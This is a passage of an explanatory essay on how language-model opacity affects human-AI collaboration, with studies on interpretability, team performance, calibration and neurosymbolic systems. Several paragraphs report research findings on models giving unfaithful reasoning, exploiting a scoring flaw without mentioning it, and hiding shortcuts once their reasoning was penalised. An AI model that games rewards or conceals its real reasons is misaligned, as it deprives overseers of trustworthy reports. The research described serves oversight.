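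### How far researchers can look inside

Interpretability researchers try to reduce the third kind of opacity by finding parts of a network's computation that correspond to concepts. This is difficult because a single artificial neuron usually helps represent many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with units that were easier to interpret, and then traced which units had influenced an answer. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, units for Texas became active and led to "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas units with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it had used Texas as an intermediate step in the original answer.

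This is real progress, but far less than a working partner would need. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of the computation, and explaining a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work, which is too long for a mechanic waiting for a thermostat.

### The model's own account

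An easier way to learn a model's reasons is to ask for them, or to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. But such an explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what actually produced the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes an unfaithful explanation from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

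Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also of Anthropic, measured how often written reasoning leaves out something that changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and R1's in 39%, after correcting for switches that would have happened by chance. The rates were lower on the harder of two sets of questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so lack of space did not cause the omissions.

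In another of their experiments, a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers during training. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Comparing results with and without a hint is a test that could also show whether Qwen3 changed the basic economy ticket because of the customer's hardship story. It doesn't require looking inside the model, but someone has to suspect the story first and then run the case again without it.

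Written reasoning is still useful. The hints were a shortcut on questions that the models could often answer without much working. On a task with many dependent steps, a model may have to write the steps down to get the answer, and then the text is more likely to show how it did so. Readers also have good reason to suspect the professor's influence when the reasoning mentions the professor, though they learn little when it doesn't.

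Training can make models leave more out of their written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have greatly overestimated its improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. So in late 2026, a leading developer still treated written reasoning as evidence worth protecting, and it would need that evidence less if it could read the model's computation directly.

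The problem also affects models that don't reason in writing. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (2025) treats mutual understanding as a central goal of work with language models, and lists unfaithful explanations among the obstacles. Explanations can also lead people to rely on a system too much. People who don't know the subject need explanations most and are least able to notice when one is wrong.

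### The argument from opacity

These points fit together into an argument that people can't really collaborate with a language model:

1. Collaboration requires mutual understanding.
2. Mutual understanding requires that each partner has access to the other's reasons.
3. A language model's opacity denies people access to its reasons.
4. So people can't collaborate with a language model.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them claims more than the evidence supports.

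Klein and colleagues support the first premise, since they count common ground and mutual predictability among the requirements of joint activity. Bratman supports it less clearly, because he argues only that his conditions are enough for acting together and leaves open whether other arrangements would also work. Researchers also disagree about how much people use common ground. In *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997), the psychologist Boaz Keysar argues that many experiments on it fit a simpler theory. If a mechanic asks for "the old thermostat" and his apprentice brings the right one, the apprentice may have considered what both of them knew, or may simply have known of only one old thermostat. A proper test would keep the apprentice's knowledge the same and vary only whether the mechanic shared it.

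Even if partners need common ground, they need only enough for their current purposes, as Clark and Brennan's criterion implies. Someone who asks a robot for a fork needs to understand very little about the robot. A better premise is that the more the partners' acts depend on each other, and the more serious a mistake would be, the better they have to understand each other.

The second premise depends on what "reasons" means. Bratman's two travellers may go to Boston for different reasons, one to see a sister and the other to look for a job, and neither needs to know the other's. But it has to be in the open that both intend to go, and how. Similarly, on the ship, Daniel can work with the robot without knowing why its model favours one diagnosis over another, but he does need to know which part it is going to fetch and whether it will stop and ask if it can't identify that part.

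The third premise does not distinguish a model's calculations from its goals and next steps, either of which opacity might hide. Zhang and Varshney point out that when people ask why someone did something, they expect to hear about goals and circumstances, not nerve cells. A model's 140 billion sums per token are more like the activity of nerve cells than like goals. Their opacity would not matter much if the model reliably stated its goals and next steps. The premise therefore depends on the further claim that the model does not state them reliably, which the experiments with hints support for some situations.

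A weaker argument still holds. People can collaborate with a model to the extent that they have good evidence of its current goals and next steps. They can get little of that evidence from the computation, and the model's statements are less reliable than they appear, so people have to rely mainly on its behaviour. If this argument is right, collaboration will be difficult, especially in unfamiliar situations, but may still be possible. Experiments with real teams are needed to measure how difficult it is in practice.

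### People are opaque to each other too

Nobody can inspect a colleague's brain, and people's accounts of themselves are often wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment much like the one with hints. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position. People still manage to collaborate with each other, so unfaithful explanations don't rule out collaboration.

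One reply is that people have another source of evidence, their resemblance to each other. According to Clark, any two adults, even from opposite ends of the world, assume that they have the same senses and that a loud noise that gets one person's attention will get the other's. They also assume that they can both attend to only a few things at once, know that objects fall, and know what it is to live among other people. So people can often predict what someone else will do by asking what they would do themselves.

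This method can be very accurate. Clark cites a study in which Columbia University students estimated how many of their peers could identify various public figures from pictures. Their estimates correlated with the actual numbers at 0.95. The method also has a known bias, because people tend to expect others to know what they know. Students who could name General Alexander Haig thought he was much more widely recognisable than students who couldn't name him thought he was. Klein and colleagues warn that the method usually fails with machines, because they work differently from the observer.

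Language models are an odd case because they are trained on human text and share much more with people than a flight computer does. A model can use an ophthalmologist's vocabulary and can give more facts about New Zealand than most people who have never been there. But people can't safely draw the same conclusions from this that they would draw about a person. When Clark learns that someone is an ophthalmologist, he assumes that she knows everything an ophthalmologist ordinarily knows. In Lindes and Skiker's storage test, ChatGPT found sensible places for most things in a kitchen but classed a house plant as perishable food. A person who could do the rest of the task would be very unlikely to make that mistake, so someone watching would not have expected it.

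A model can also state what it knows correctly and still act against it. In Winikoff's drone test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the priorities in the right order after making a choice that went against them. People do this too, but in familiar circumstances, such as when they are tired or in a hurry. A colleague can often see those circumstances coming, whereas a model's lapses have fewer outward signs.

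People might learn a model's habits as they learn a colleague's, so opacity need not be a permanent barrier. Klein and colleagues note that members of skilled teams become predictable to each other through long experience, while organisations with high staff turnover compensate with explicit procedures. Language models also change often. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 all appeared in the second half of 2025, and what users had learned about one did not necessarily hold for the next. This supports using explicit rules that stay the same when the model changes.

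### When reliable behaviour is enough

Rescue teams work with dogs whose methods they couldn't describe. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military teams, uses the examples of search dogs and drones to argue that a team member needn't work the way a human would. A handler knows what the dog's signal means and how often it has been right, and perhaps people need to know only the same about a language model's output.

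Some of the literature on automation supports this view. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) names two basic properties that designers should give an automated partner. People must be able to see what it is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it. Neither property requires access to the computation, since a controller that announces its next step and waits for objections would have both.

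When the situation is new, a good record is weaker evidence than an explanation, because different methods can produce the same record. Suppose one model compares only the dates of booking and cancellation, as Qwen3 did, while another counts the hours between them, and their answers differ on 2% of requests. There is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that the two models would give identical answers in 50 test cases. A faithful account of each calculation would show the difference immediately and help people predict how each model would handle new requests.

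Nobody needs the model's reasons for this error, since the guardrail counts the hours itself. Reliable behaviour is also enough where there are many similar cases, conditions don't change, and people can notice and undo a mistake. It is less adequate for the responsiveness Daniel needs, because each breakdown is a little different and he has to decide on the spot whether the robot has understood him. A dog's handler can judge this more easily because the dog has a narrow job and a few signals, while a language model will attempt nearly anything and describe it fluently whether or not it goes well.

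### Tools and partners

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that designers should stop describing AI systems as teammates, which may mislead and disappoint people, and think of them as "supertools" or "active appliances" under human control. People don't need mutual understanding with a tool, so if he is right, the argument from opacity rests on a standard that models never had to meet.

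The National Academies' committee replied that the team metaphor is useful because it directs attention to interdependence. A soldier relies on a map, but the map doesn't act on its own or depend on the soldier. The committee didn't claim that the machine is equal to the person in authority or responsibility. It also said that a human-AI team will outperform its members only if, among other things, the humans can understand and predict the AI system. That condition still applies if the AI is an appliance, as Shneiderman describes it, because a person can't control an appliance without being able to predict what it will do.

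The choice between "tool" and "partner" may also be too coarse. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a profile of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner has most of these capacities, but only to a low degree. On this view, people should need to know more about a system as its capacities increase. They need to check the accuracy of a program that only translates a customer's message, but a program that sets its own intermediate goals and acts on them for an hour also has to show them those goals.

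People may treat a system as a partner whatever its designers call it. In *What Do You Mean?* (Habibi, Ha and colleagues, 2025), 36 participants discussed with a chatbot what words such as "good" meant in a given situation. In one of the two studies, the chatbot first linked a "good activity" for a visiting friend to something thrilling, then mentioned that the friend loved baking and could take a bread-making class. Across the studies, participants changed their definitions in response to the chatbot's suggestions, particularly when it introduced social details like these. Habibi and colleagues conclude that shared understanding emerges from two-way exchange. But the chatbot in the baking scenario followed a script written before the study, so at least there, only the participants adapted to their partner, though such a conversation can feel mutual.

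Zhang and Varshney reject the idea of a model as a partner for a different reason. They think joint action takes place between conscious beings who recognise each other and can give each other reasons, and that a program that modelled human minds perfectly would still only simulate this. Their argument depends on the claim that AI systems lack consciousness, which they do little to defend. If the argument succeeds, it rules out even a completely transparent model as a partner, so it is not an argument from opacity.

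They make a more practical point that applies even to tools. A sailor in a storm may not know why he is hauling on a rope, but he can refer anyone who asks to the captain, who does. An artist who uses an AI tool to shade part of a drawing may have nobody to refer to, and can say only that the program did it this way. The airline's clerks are in the same position if they pass on a model's refusal. The customer is entitled to ask why, but the clerk can't find the answer in the model's computation, and the model's own explanation may be plausible without being true. If a rule decided the case, the clerk could pass on its trace, though this would explain only the part of the decision that the rule made.

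## What does opacity cost when people and models work together?

A clerk who can't find out why a model refused a request may defend a wrong refusal, overturn a correct one, or lose ten minutes checking. These problems may have causes other than opacity. The model may be weak, or the airline may have divided the work badly or given the clerk no reason to care. The best evidence of opacity's effects comes from experiments that keep the model's answers the same and change only what people see alongside them. Most studies of human-AI teams instead compare the team's results with those of people working alone, and only a minority also test the AI by itself.

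### Do teams beat their better member?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

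The size and direction of this difference depended on the task and on who was stronger:

| Comparison with the better of the two | *g* |
|---|---|
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

In a decision task, people choose from fixed options, such as when judging whether a hotel review is fake. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and may be due to chance, but the difference between it and the loss in decision tasks is statistically significant.

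Two tasks from one experiment show how the results of collaboration can depend on whether people or the AI are better at the task. The AI recognised fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, and together they reached 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

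Simple arithmetic also works against a person who supervises a strong AI. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *w* the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overrules, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. The team beats the AI only if

$$(1-a)\,c > a\,w$$

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person overrules 5% of its correct answers, the person has to correct 45% of its errors for the pair to be as accurate as the AI alone. If the AI is right 98% of the time and the person still overrules 5% of its correct answers, even correcting every error would not be enough. The same holds for a perfectly transparent AI, unless the transparency helps the person decide when to overrule it.

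Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative AI. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the analysis showed no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022–23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), the same team that did the 2024 analysis, repeated it for generative AI alone in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers also tested the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers, but the loss did not disappear when language models replaced older systems.

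Some teams do beat their better member. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed how 667 people answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone 71% and the small Llama 3.1 8B alone 39%. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and the pairs did better than GPT-4o alone. Talking to Llama raised it by 16 points, although Llama was less accurate than the average person. People improved even on questions that the model could not answer by itself.

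Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to older data from 1,621 people, some of whom received an AI's answer with an explanation but could not reply to the AI. On every question the AI got wrong, the people it advised did worse than people working alone. The tasks and AI systems also differed between the two datasets, so conversation may not fully explain the contrast. But nobody in either dataset could follow the AI's computation, so opacity alone does not determine whether working with an AI helps or hurts.

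### What models know and what people think they know

A supervisor who can tell good answers from bad ones avoids both kinds of error in the formula above. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this in experiments with 301 participants. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which they computed from token probabilities and did not show to participants.

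They scored both with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Model | Model's own probability | People who read its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models contained usable information about their own errors, but people who read their explanations got hardly any of it. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The size of the overestimate may differ in everyday use, because the researchers chose unusually many questions on which the models had low confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right.

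In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54, compared with 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]"). To simulate explanations that matched the model's own probability, the researchers selected the responses whose wording happened to fit. With these responses, people's estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

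Participants who could better judge the model did not give better answers. They mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful may be more useful to an airline clerk who can call a supervisor.

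Asking a model how confident it is may not produce such a warning. All the models tested in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) overestimated how many of 1,140 programming tasks they would solve. In *SciPredict* (2026), where models predicted the results of scientific experiments, their stated confidence did not separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues instead used token probabilities, which earlier research had found more accurate than stated confidence.

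### When explanations help and when they mislead

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that separates the effect of an explanation from that of the answer. In it, 308 people each answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that people usually get wrong without help. They varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether people could click on three sources. The table shows how often people then gave the correct answer.

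| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations increased agreement with the model whether or not it was right. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

An explanation can therefore improve people's accuracy overall even though it makes some errors more convincing. Without sources, it added 11.0 points when the model was right and cost 4.6 when the model was wrong. If the model is right with probability *a*, the net effect in percentage points is

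$$11.0\,a - 4.6\,(1-a)$$

This is positive if the model is right more than 29% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the model has to be right more than 81% of the time. For people who already have sources, adding an explanation gains 6.5 points on right answers and loses 8.7 on wrong ones, so the model has to be right more than 57% of the time even if both mistakes do equal harm. These thresholds assume that people would react the same way to a model that was seldom wrong.

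This arithmetic may also explain a difference between the two meta-analyses. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In 2026, they found a larger improvement over people alone when the AI gave explanations (*p* = 0.002). Perhaps newer systems are right more often, so encouraging people to agree with them improves results. But the 2026 comparison is exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

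Explanations can also expose an error if readers can check part of them. One explanation in the 308-person experiment supported the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this, and people answered more accurately when an explanation did so.

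People may be worse at finding errors in the reasoning formats they prefer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. They used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six, and planted a single error in some of the texts. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or broke the problem into parts, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they reported high trust but little willingness to check. The study is small, and GPT-5's natural errors may be harder or easier to spot than planted ones.

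### Expecting a model to succeed where a person would

People also have to decide which tasks to give a model before they see its answer. They often judge this from a few earlier answers, as they would with a new colleague. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such judgements. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could revise the estimate. People who saw a correct answer about the positions of players in a football team became more confident about a nearly identical puzzle, which Llama 2 got wrong.

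Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict these revisions and compared the predicted expectations with the performance of eight models. With equal weight on right and wrong answers, GPT-4 matched expectations best. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 came last, with a score of 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca came first, with 0.392. At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt answers that turn out to be wrong, so the two models differ by a point or two of misplaced confidence. The finding is therefore better evidence that people overestimate all these models than that they overestimate the strongest one most.

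Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI. This expectation is sometimes right. In *SciPredict*, models were more accurate on the questions that people rated easier, and people's ratings predicted the models' success better than the models' own confidence did.

Expectations also matter for questions with no single right answer, such as how much risk to take with someone's savings. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had people make economic choices and then predict what GPT-4o would choose for a human user, paying a bonus for accurate predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. People also expected GPT-4o to choose roughly as they themselves had.

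He and colleagues describe the predicted choice as

$$\rho x + (1-\rho)\,m + r\,b$$

where *x* is the person's own choice, *m* is the average human choice, and *b* is the difference between the model's choice and that average. The number ρ measures how far people project their own preferences onto the model, and *r* how much of the model's difference from people they anticipate. Someone with accurate beliefs has a ρ of 0 and an *r* of 1. Suppose people invest $50 of every $100 on average, one user would invest $70, and the model would invest $90. If the user's ρ is 0.5 and her *r* is 0.25, she expects the model to invest 35 + 25 + 10 = $70, exactly what she would do herself. She may then delegate a decision that she would have kept had she known the real figure.

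More experience with AI did not make the predictions more accurate. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment with other people in place of GPT-4o, participants projected their own preferences just as strongly, but their predictions were substantially better. Projection causes fewer errors between people because they resemble each other more than they resemble the model.

Even direct feedback corrects expectations slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between them. Biswas and colleagues compared people's changing estimates of its accuracy with Bayes' rule, which can treat a prior belief as a number of imagined earlier trials:

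$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{s_0 + s}{n_0 + n}$$

Here $s_0$ and $n_0$ are the imagined successes and trials, and *s* and *n* are the observed ones. A user who starts as if the AI had been right 8 times out of 10, and then sees it get 5 of the next 10 right, should lower her estimate from 80% to 65%. The participants adjusted about half as much as they should have, and a user who did the same would lower her estimate only to 72.5%.

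They also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. If their estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. That may be reasonable for a single system, since success at one task can be evidence about another. But it misleads them when a model is good at correcting grammar and poor at planning a trip.

### When an update breaks what people have learned

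Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, list inconsistent behaviour among twelve obstacles to common ground between people and AI agents. Software updates can make this inconsistency worse. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and other colleagues showed, with a simpler kind of AI, that an update that makes the system more accurate can still make the team less accurate, because the system makes new errors in cases where users have learned to trust it.

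Suppose an airline uses a model to answer questions, 80% of them about dates and 20% about insurance. The model gets every date question right but half the insurance questions wrong, so its accuracy is 90%. A clerk who has learned this checks every insurance answer and corrects the errors, so the team makes no mistakes. The airline then switches to a new model that gets 95% of each kind right. If the clerk still checks only the insurance answers, the 5% of date answers that are now wrong go through, and the team's accuracy falls to 96% even though the model has improved.

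Comparable measurements for language models are hard to find. In this example, a note from the developer that date answers had become less reliable would be enough for the clerk, who would not need to understand the new model's computation.

### The time that checking takes

The experiment with 308 people also recorded how long they spent on each question. With only the model's answer, they took an average of 1.05 minutes when it was right and 0.89 when it was wrong. With sources as well, they took 1.24 and 1.39 minutes. Sources therefore added about 11 seconds when the answer was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong, and the extra time was more useful when it was wrong. Some people may have noticed a conflict between the answer and a source and tried to resolve it. In about three quarters of cases, people did not open any source.

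Checking an agent's work can take much longer than checking a fact. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that, when fixing a bug, might misdiagnose it, remove an unrelated feature, introduce a security hole, or make a change so convoluted that it takes a long time to review. They argue that people need easy ways to verify both what the agent plans to do and what it has done, but they don't measure how much time this would save.

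Reading a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily save time. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long chains of reasoning repetitive and hard to follow, especially when the model corrected itself. Some still searched the web to verify individual steps.

### Failures to repair a misunderstanding

If people find a mistake when checking a model's work, they can tell the model what is wrong and ask it to try again. Saqr, Misiejuk and López-Pernas (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI*, studied how students on a network science course did this. The students had to get a language model to generate networks with particular properties, such as having 30 to 50 points, with one point more central than any other.

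Saqr and colleagues classified the students' prompts. Instructions (249) and specifications (239) were the most common, while 57 prompts disagreed with the model's output and 15 agreed with it. Students often had long exchanges in which the output still didn't match their requests. One student complained that a list of bands was "still short" and had to repeat a condition that every band should meet. The researchers describe the pattern as students repeatedly giving orders rather than negotiating.

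The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the students would have done better with a more transparent model or a human partner. They could see that a list was too short, but not whether the model had misunderstood the condition, lost track of it or been unable to meet it. The students would need to reply differently in each case.

People differ in how well they handle this. Riedl and Weidmann scored the prompts in their conversational data for signs that the person was thinking about what the AI knew or intended. People who did this more gained more from working with the model, although they were no better at solving problems alone. Each person also tended to get better responses when their prompts showed more of this thinking. These are correlations, so they don't prove that teaching people to think this way would help.

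### How much of the cost comes from opacity?

Steyvers and colleagues measured the clearest harm from opacity. The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while people without access to those probabilities could barely tell them apart. Wording that conveyed the probabilities narrowed this gap. This kind of opacity is also the easiest to reduce, because a developer can display a probability without anyone understanding how the network arrived at it. The experiments showed that opacity made it harder for people to recognise errors, but did not show that it left them with fewer correct answers.

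The experiment with explanations and sources is weaker evidence about opacity than it first appears, because neither the explanations nor the sources showed how a model had reached its answer. ChatGPT wrote a justification for whichever answer the researchers specified, right or wrong, and the sources came from a different system, Perplexity. Yet sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. For factual questions, people may therefore benefit more from evidence about the answer than from an account of the model's reasoning. People have to look up Brazil's population because the model is unreliable, and they would also have to do so with a fully transparent model that was sometimes wrong.

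Wrong expectations about models come partly from general human habits. People also project their preferences onto each other, and underreaction to evidence is a well-known bias in many settings without AI. Opacity may make these habits harder to correct, because users don't know how the model chooses and have to guess. None of these experiments tested whether knowing this would help.

The losses in team performance are the hardest to attribute. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work came closer to their better member's performance or surpassed it more often (*p* = 0.031). Paid online workers also benefited less from AI than other participants, which may be because they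 had weaker incentives or knew less about the task. Neither analysis compared an opaque system with a transparent version of the same system.

Nobody can yet run that comparison properly for a language model, because it would require showing half the participants a complete and faithful account of the model's computation. Researchers have instead measured the effect of showing people more text, more evidence or a better signal of doubt. The 0.35 by which teams fell short of their better member is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the harm from opacity, since it includes losses with other causes and leaves out harms such as the time people spend checking.

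## Do symbolic parts make the whole system understandable?

When a hybrid system refuses a customer's request by applying a fixed rule, an airline clerk can read the rule instead of guessing what a language model was doing. This should reduce some of the problems caused by opacity, such as the time checking takes. But the system still uses the model to interpret the customer's message, and people can't understand that part any better than before.

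### One refusal, step by step

Suppose a customer with an insured economy ticket, booked 26 hours ago, writes, "My conference has moved online and my daughter has a fever, so please cancel my flight." The insurance covers a child's illness but not a change of plans. The model records the reason as "change of plans" and quotes "My conference has moved online" as its source. A program confirms that these words appear in the message, and the request is denied under the cancellation rule.

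| Part of the decision | Where it came from | What the clerk can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Booking age, cabin, insurance | Booking records | The records |
| "Change of plans" | Language model | The label and the quotation, but not why the model chose them |
| Refusal | Rule | The rule and the value of each condition |

The trace faithfully explains what the program did, but the refusal is still wrong because the model overlooked the fever. The quotation check couldn't catch this error because the customer did mention the conference.

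A clerk who sees the trace next to the original message could spot the mistake in seconds. But the clerk can't tell why the model recorded the conference instead of the fever. The model may record whichever reason comes first, or it may associate the word "conference" with business travel. The clerk therefore can't predict which messages it will misread next.

The trace does narrow what the clerk has to check. If booking records alone settle 900 of 1,000 requests, the clerk has to compare the recorded reason with the message in only the other 100. Handschuh and colleagues similarly used recorded verdicts to find the fault in their triage flow.

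However, all 1,000 decisions depend on the model having accurately recorded what the customer wanted. If a customer asks what a cancellation would cost and the model records a request to cancel, the trace will correctly justify a cancellation that nobody requested. According to Handschuh and colleagues, the main safeguard is to translate the recorded request back into words and show it to the customer.

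A second model can also check the first. Handschuh and colleagues cite a hackathon project in which a second model read the facts back from 2,078 written instructions. This reduced the share of instructions with a changed meaning from 4.6% to 0.2%. The checker needs to be a different model or have a different prompt; otherwise it may repeat the first model's mistake. Agreement between the two makes a reading more credible, but it doesn't explain how either model produced it.

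### Symbols as a shared language

People have to exchange information with a system even if its calculations stay opaque. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) argues that this exchange needs symbols, explicit concepts that people already use. One alternative is for people to learn the machine's internal representations. Another is for both sides to exchange raw data, such as images or recordings of movements, but Kambhampati and colleagues consider this far too tiring for anything complicated. An airline could try to teach a clerk the 24-hour rule by showing hundreds of accepted and refused bookings, but stating the rule in one sentence is much easier.

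Under their argument, a neural network can make the decisions while a separate layer translates between its data and human concepts, so the system doesn't have to reason in symbols. The concepts have to come from people, because the ones a network develops may mean nothing to them.

One of the systems they describe answers questions such as "Why this plan and not that one?" It samples the opaque decision-maker to learn which conditions seem necessary for an action, then states those conditions in concepts the user has supplied, along with its uncertainty about them. If it can't find an explanation, it takes this as a sign that its vocabulary lacks a concept. The explanation is therefore an approximation built from outside the decision-maker, so it can be clear but wrong.

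Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that any learned link between symbols and data is "noisy at best" and that the vocabulary will usually be incomplete. The airline and its customer may both understand "illness", but the model still has to decide whether a particular message describes an illness. If the only permitted reasons are illness, bereavement and a change of plans, a customer whose passport was stolen fits none of them.

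Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, turn the idea of a shared language into a general design. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Their framework centres on a store of rules and facts that both people and AI components can use. One component determines in advance whether a person or the AI should do a task, and another determines afterwards whether a person should review the AI's result. People can correct the store, and another component adds knowledge from experience.

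In their driving example, one rule gives control to the AI when the driver's fatigue exceeds a limit. The driver can read this rule, but the fatigue score may come from sensors that track signals such as eye movement. She would know that the AI took over because her fatigue score was too high, but she might not know why the score was high.

Scaraggi and colleagues describe how the proposed framework would apply to driving and to sorting security alerts. They argue that it would make systems easier to interpret and help people avoid trusting them too much or too little, but they report no experiment that tests this. They also review some hybrid systems with measured results. In one, a language model planned cooking and cleaning tasks better when it also had human corrections and a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. This is evidence of better performance, but it doesn't show that people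 understood the system better.

They also warn that some neurosymbolic methods only penalise a network for breaking a rule during training, which doesn't guarantee that it will follow the rule later. A clerk who read such a rule in the shared store might wrongly expect the system always to follow it, so people need to know whether anything enforces a rule as well as what it says.

Another hybrid in their review addresses the clerk's problem more directly. Language models extract facts from patients' health records and sort them under a clinical trial's entry criteria. A research coordinator then inspects the evidence, resolves anything ambiguous and decides whether the patient is eligible. This makes the models' readings easier to check, although checking them takes the coordinator time.

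### Explaining only the difference

A full trace may include much that people already know. Model reconciliation instead looks for the smallest correction to a person's understanding of a task that makes the system's plan look sensible. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method for robots that plan with explicit rules.

Let $M_H$ be the person's picture of the task, and let $\pi$ be the robot's plan. The robot looks for the smallest set of corrections $E$, all of them true according to its own model, such that

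$$C(\pi, M_H + E) = C^*(M_H + E)$$

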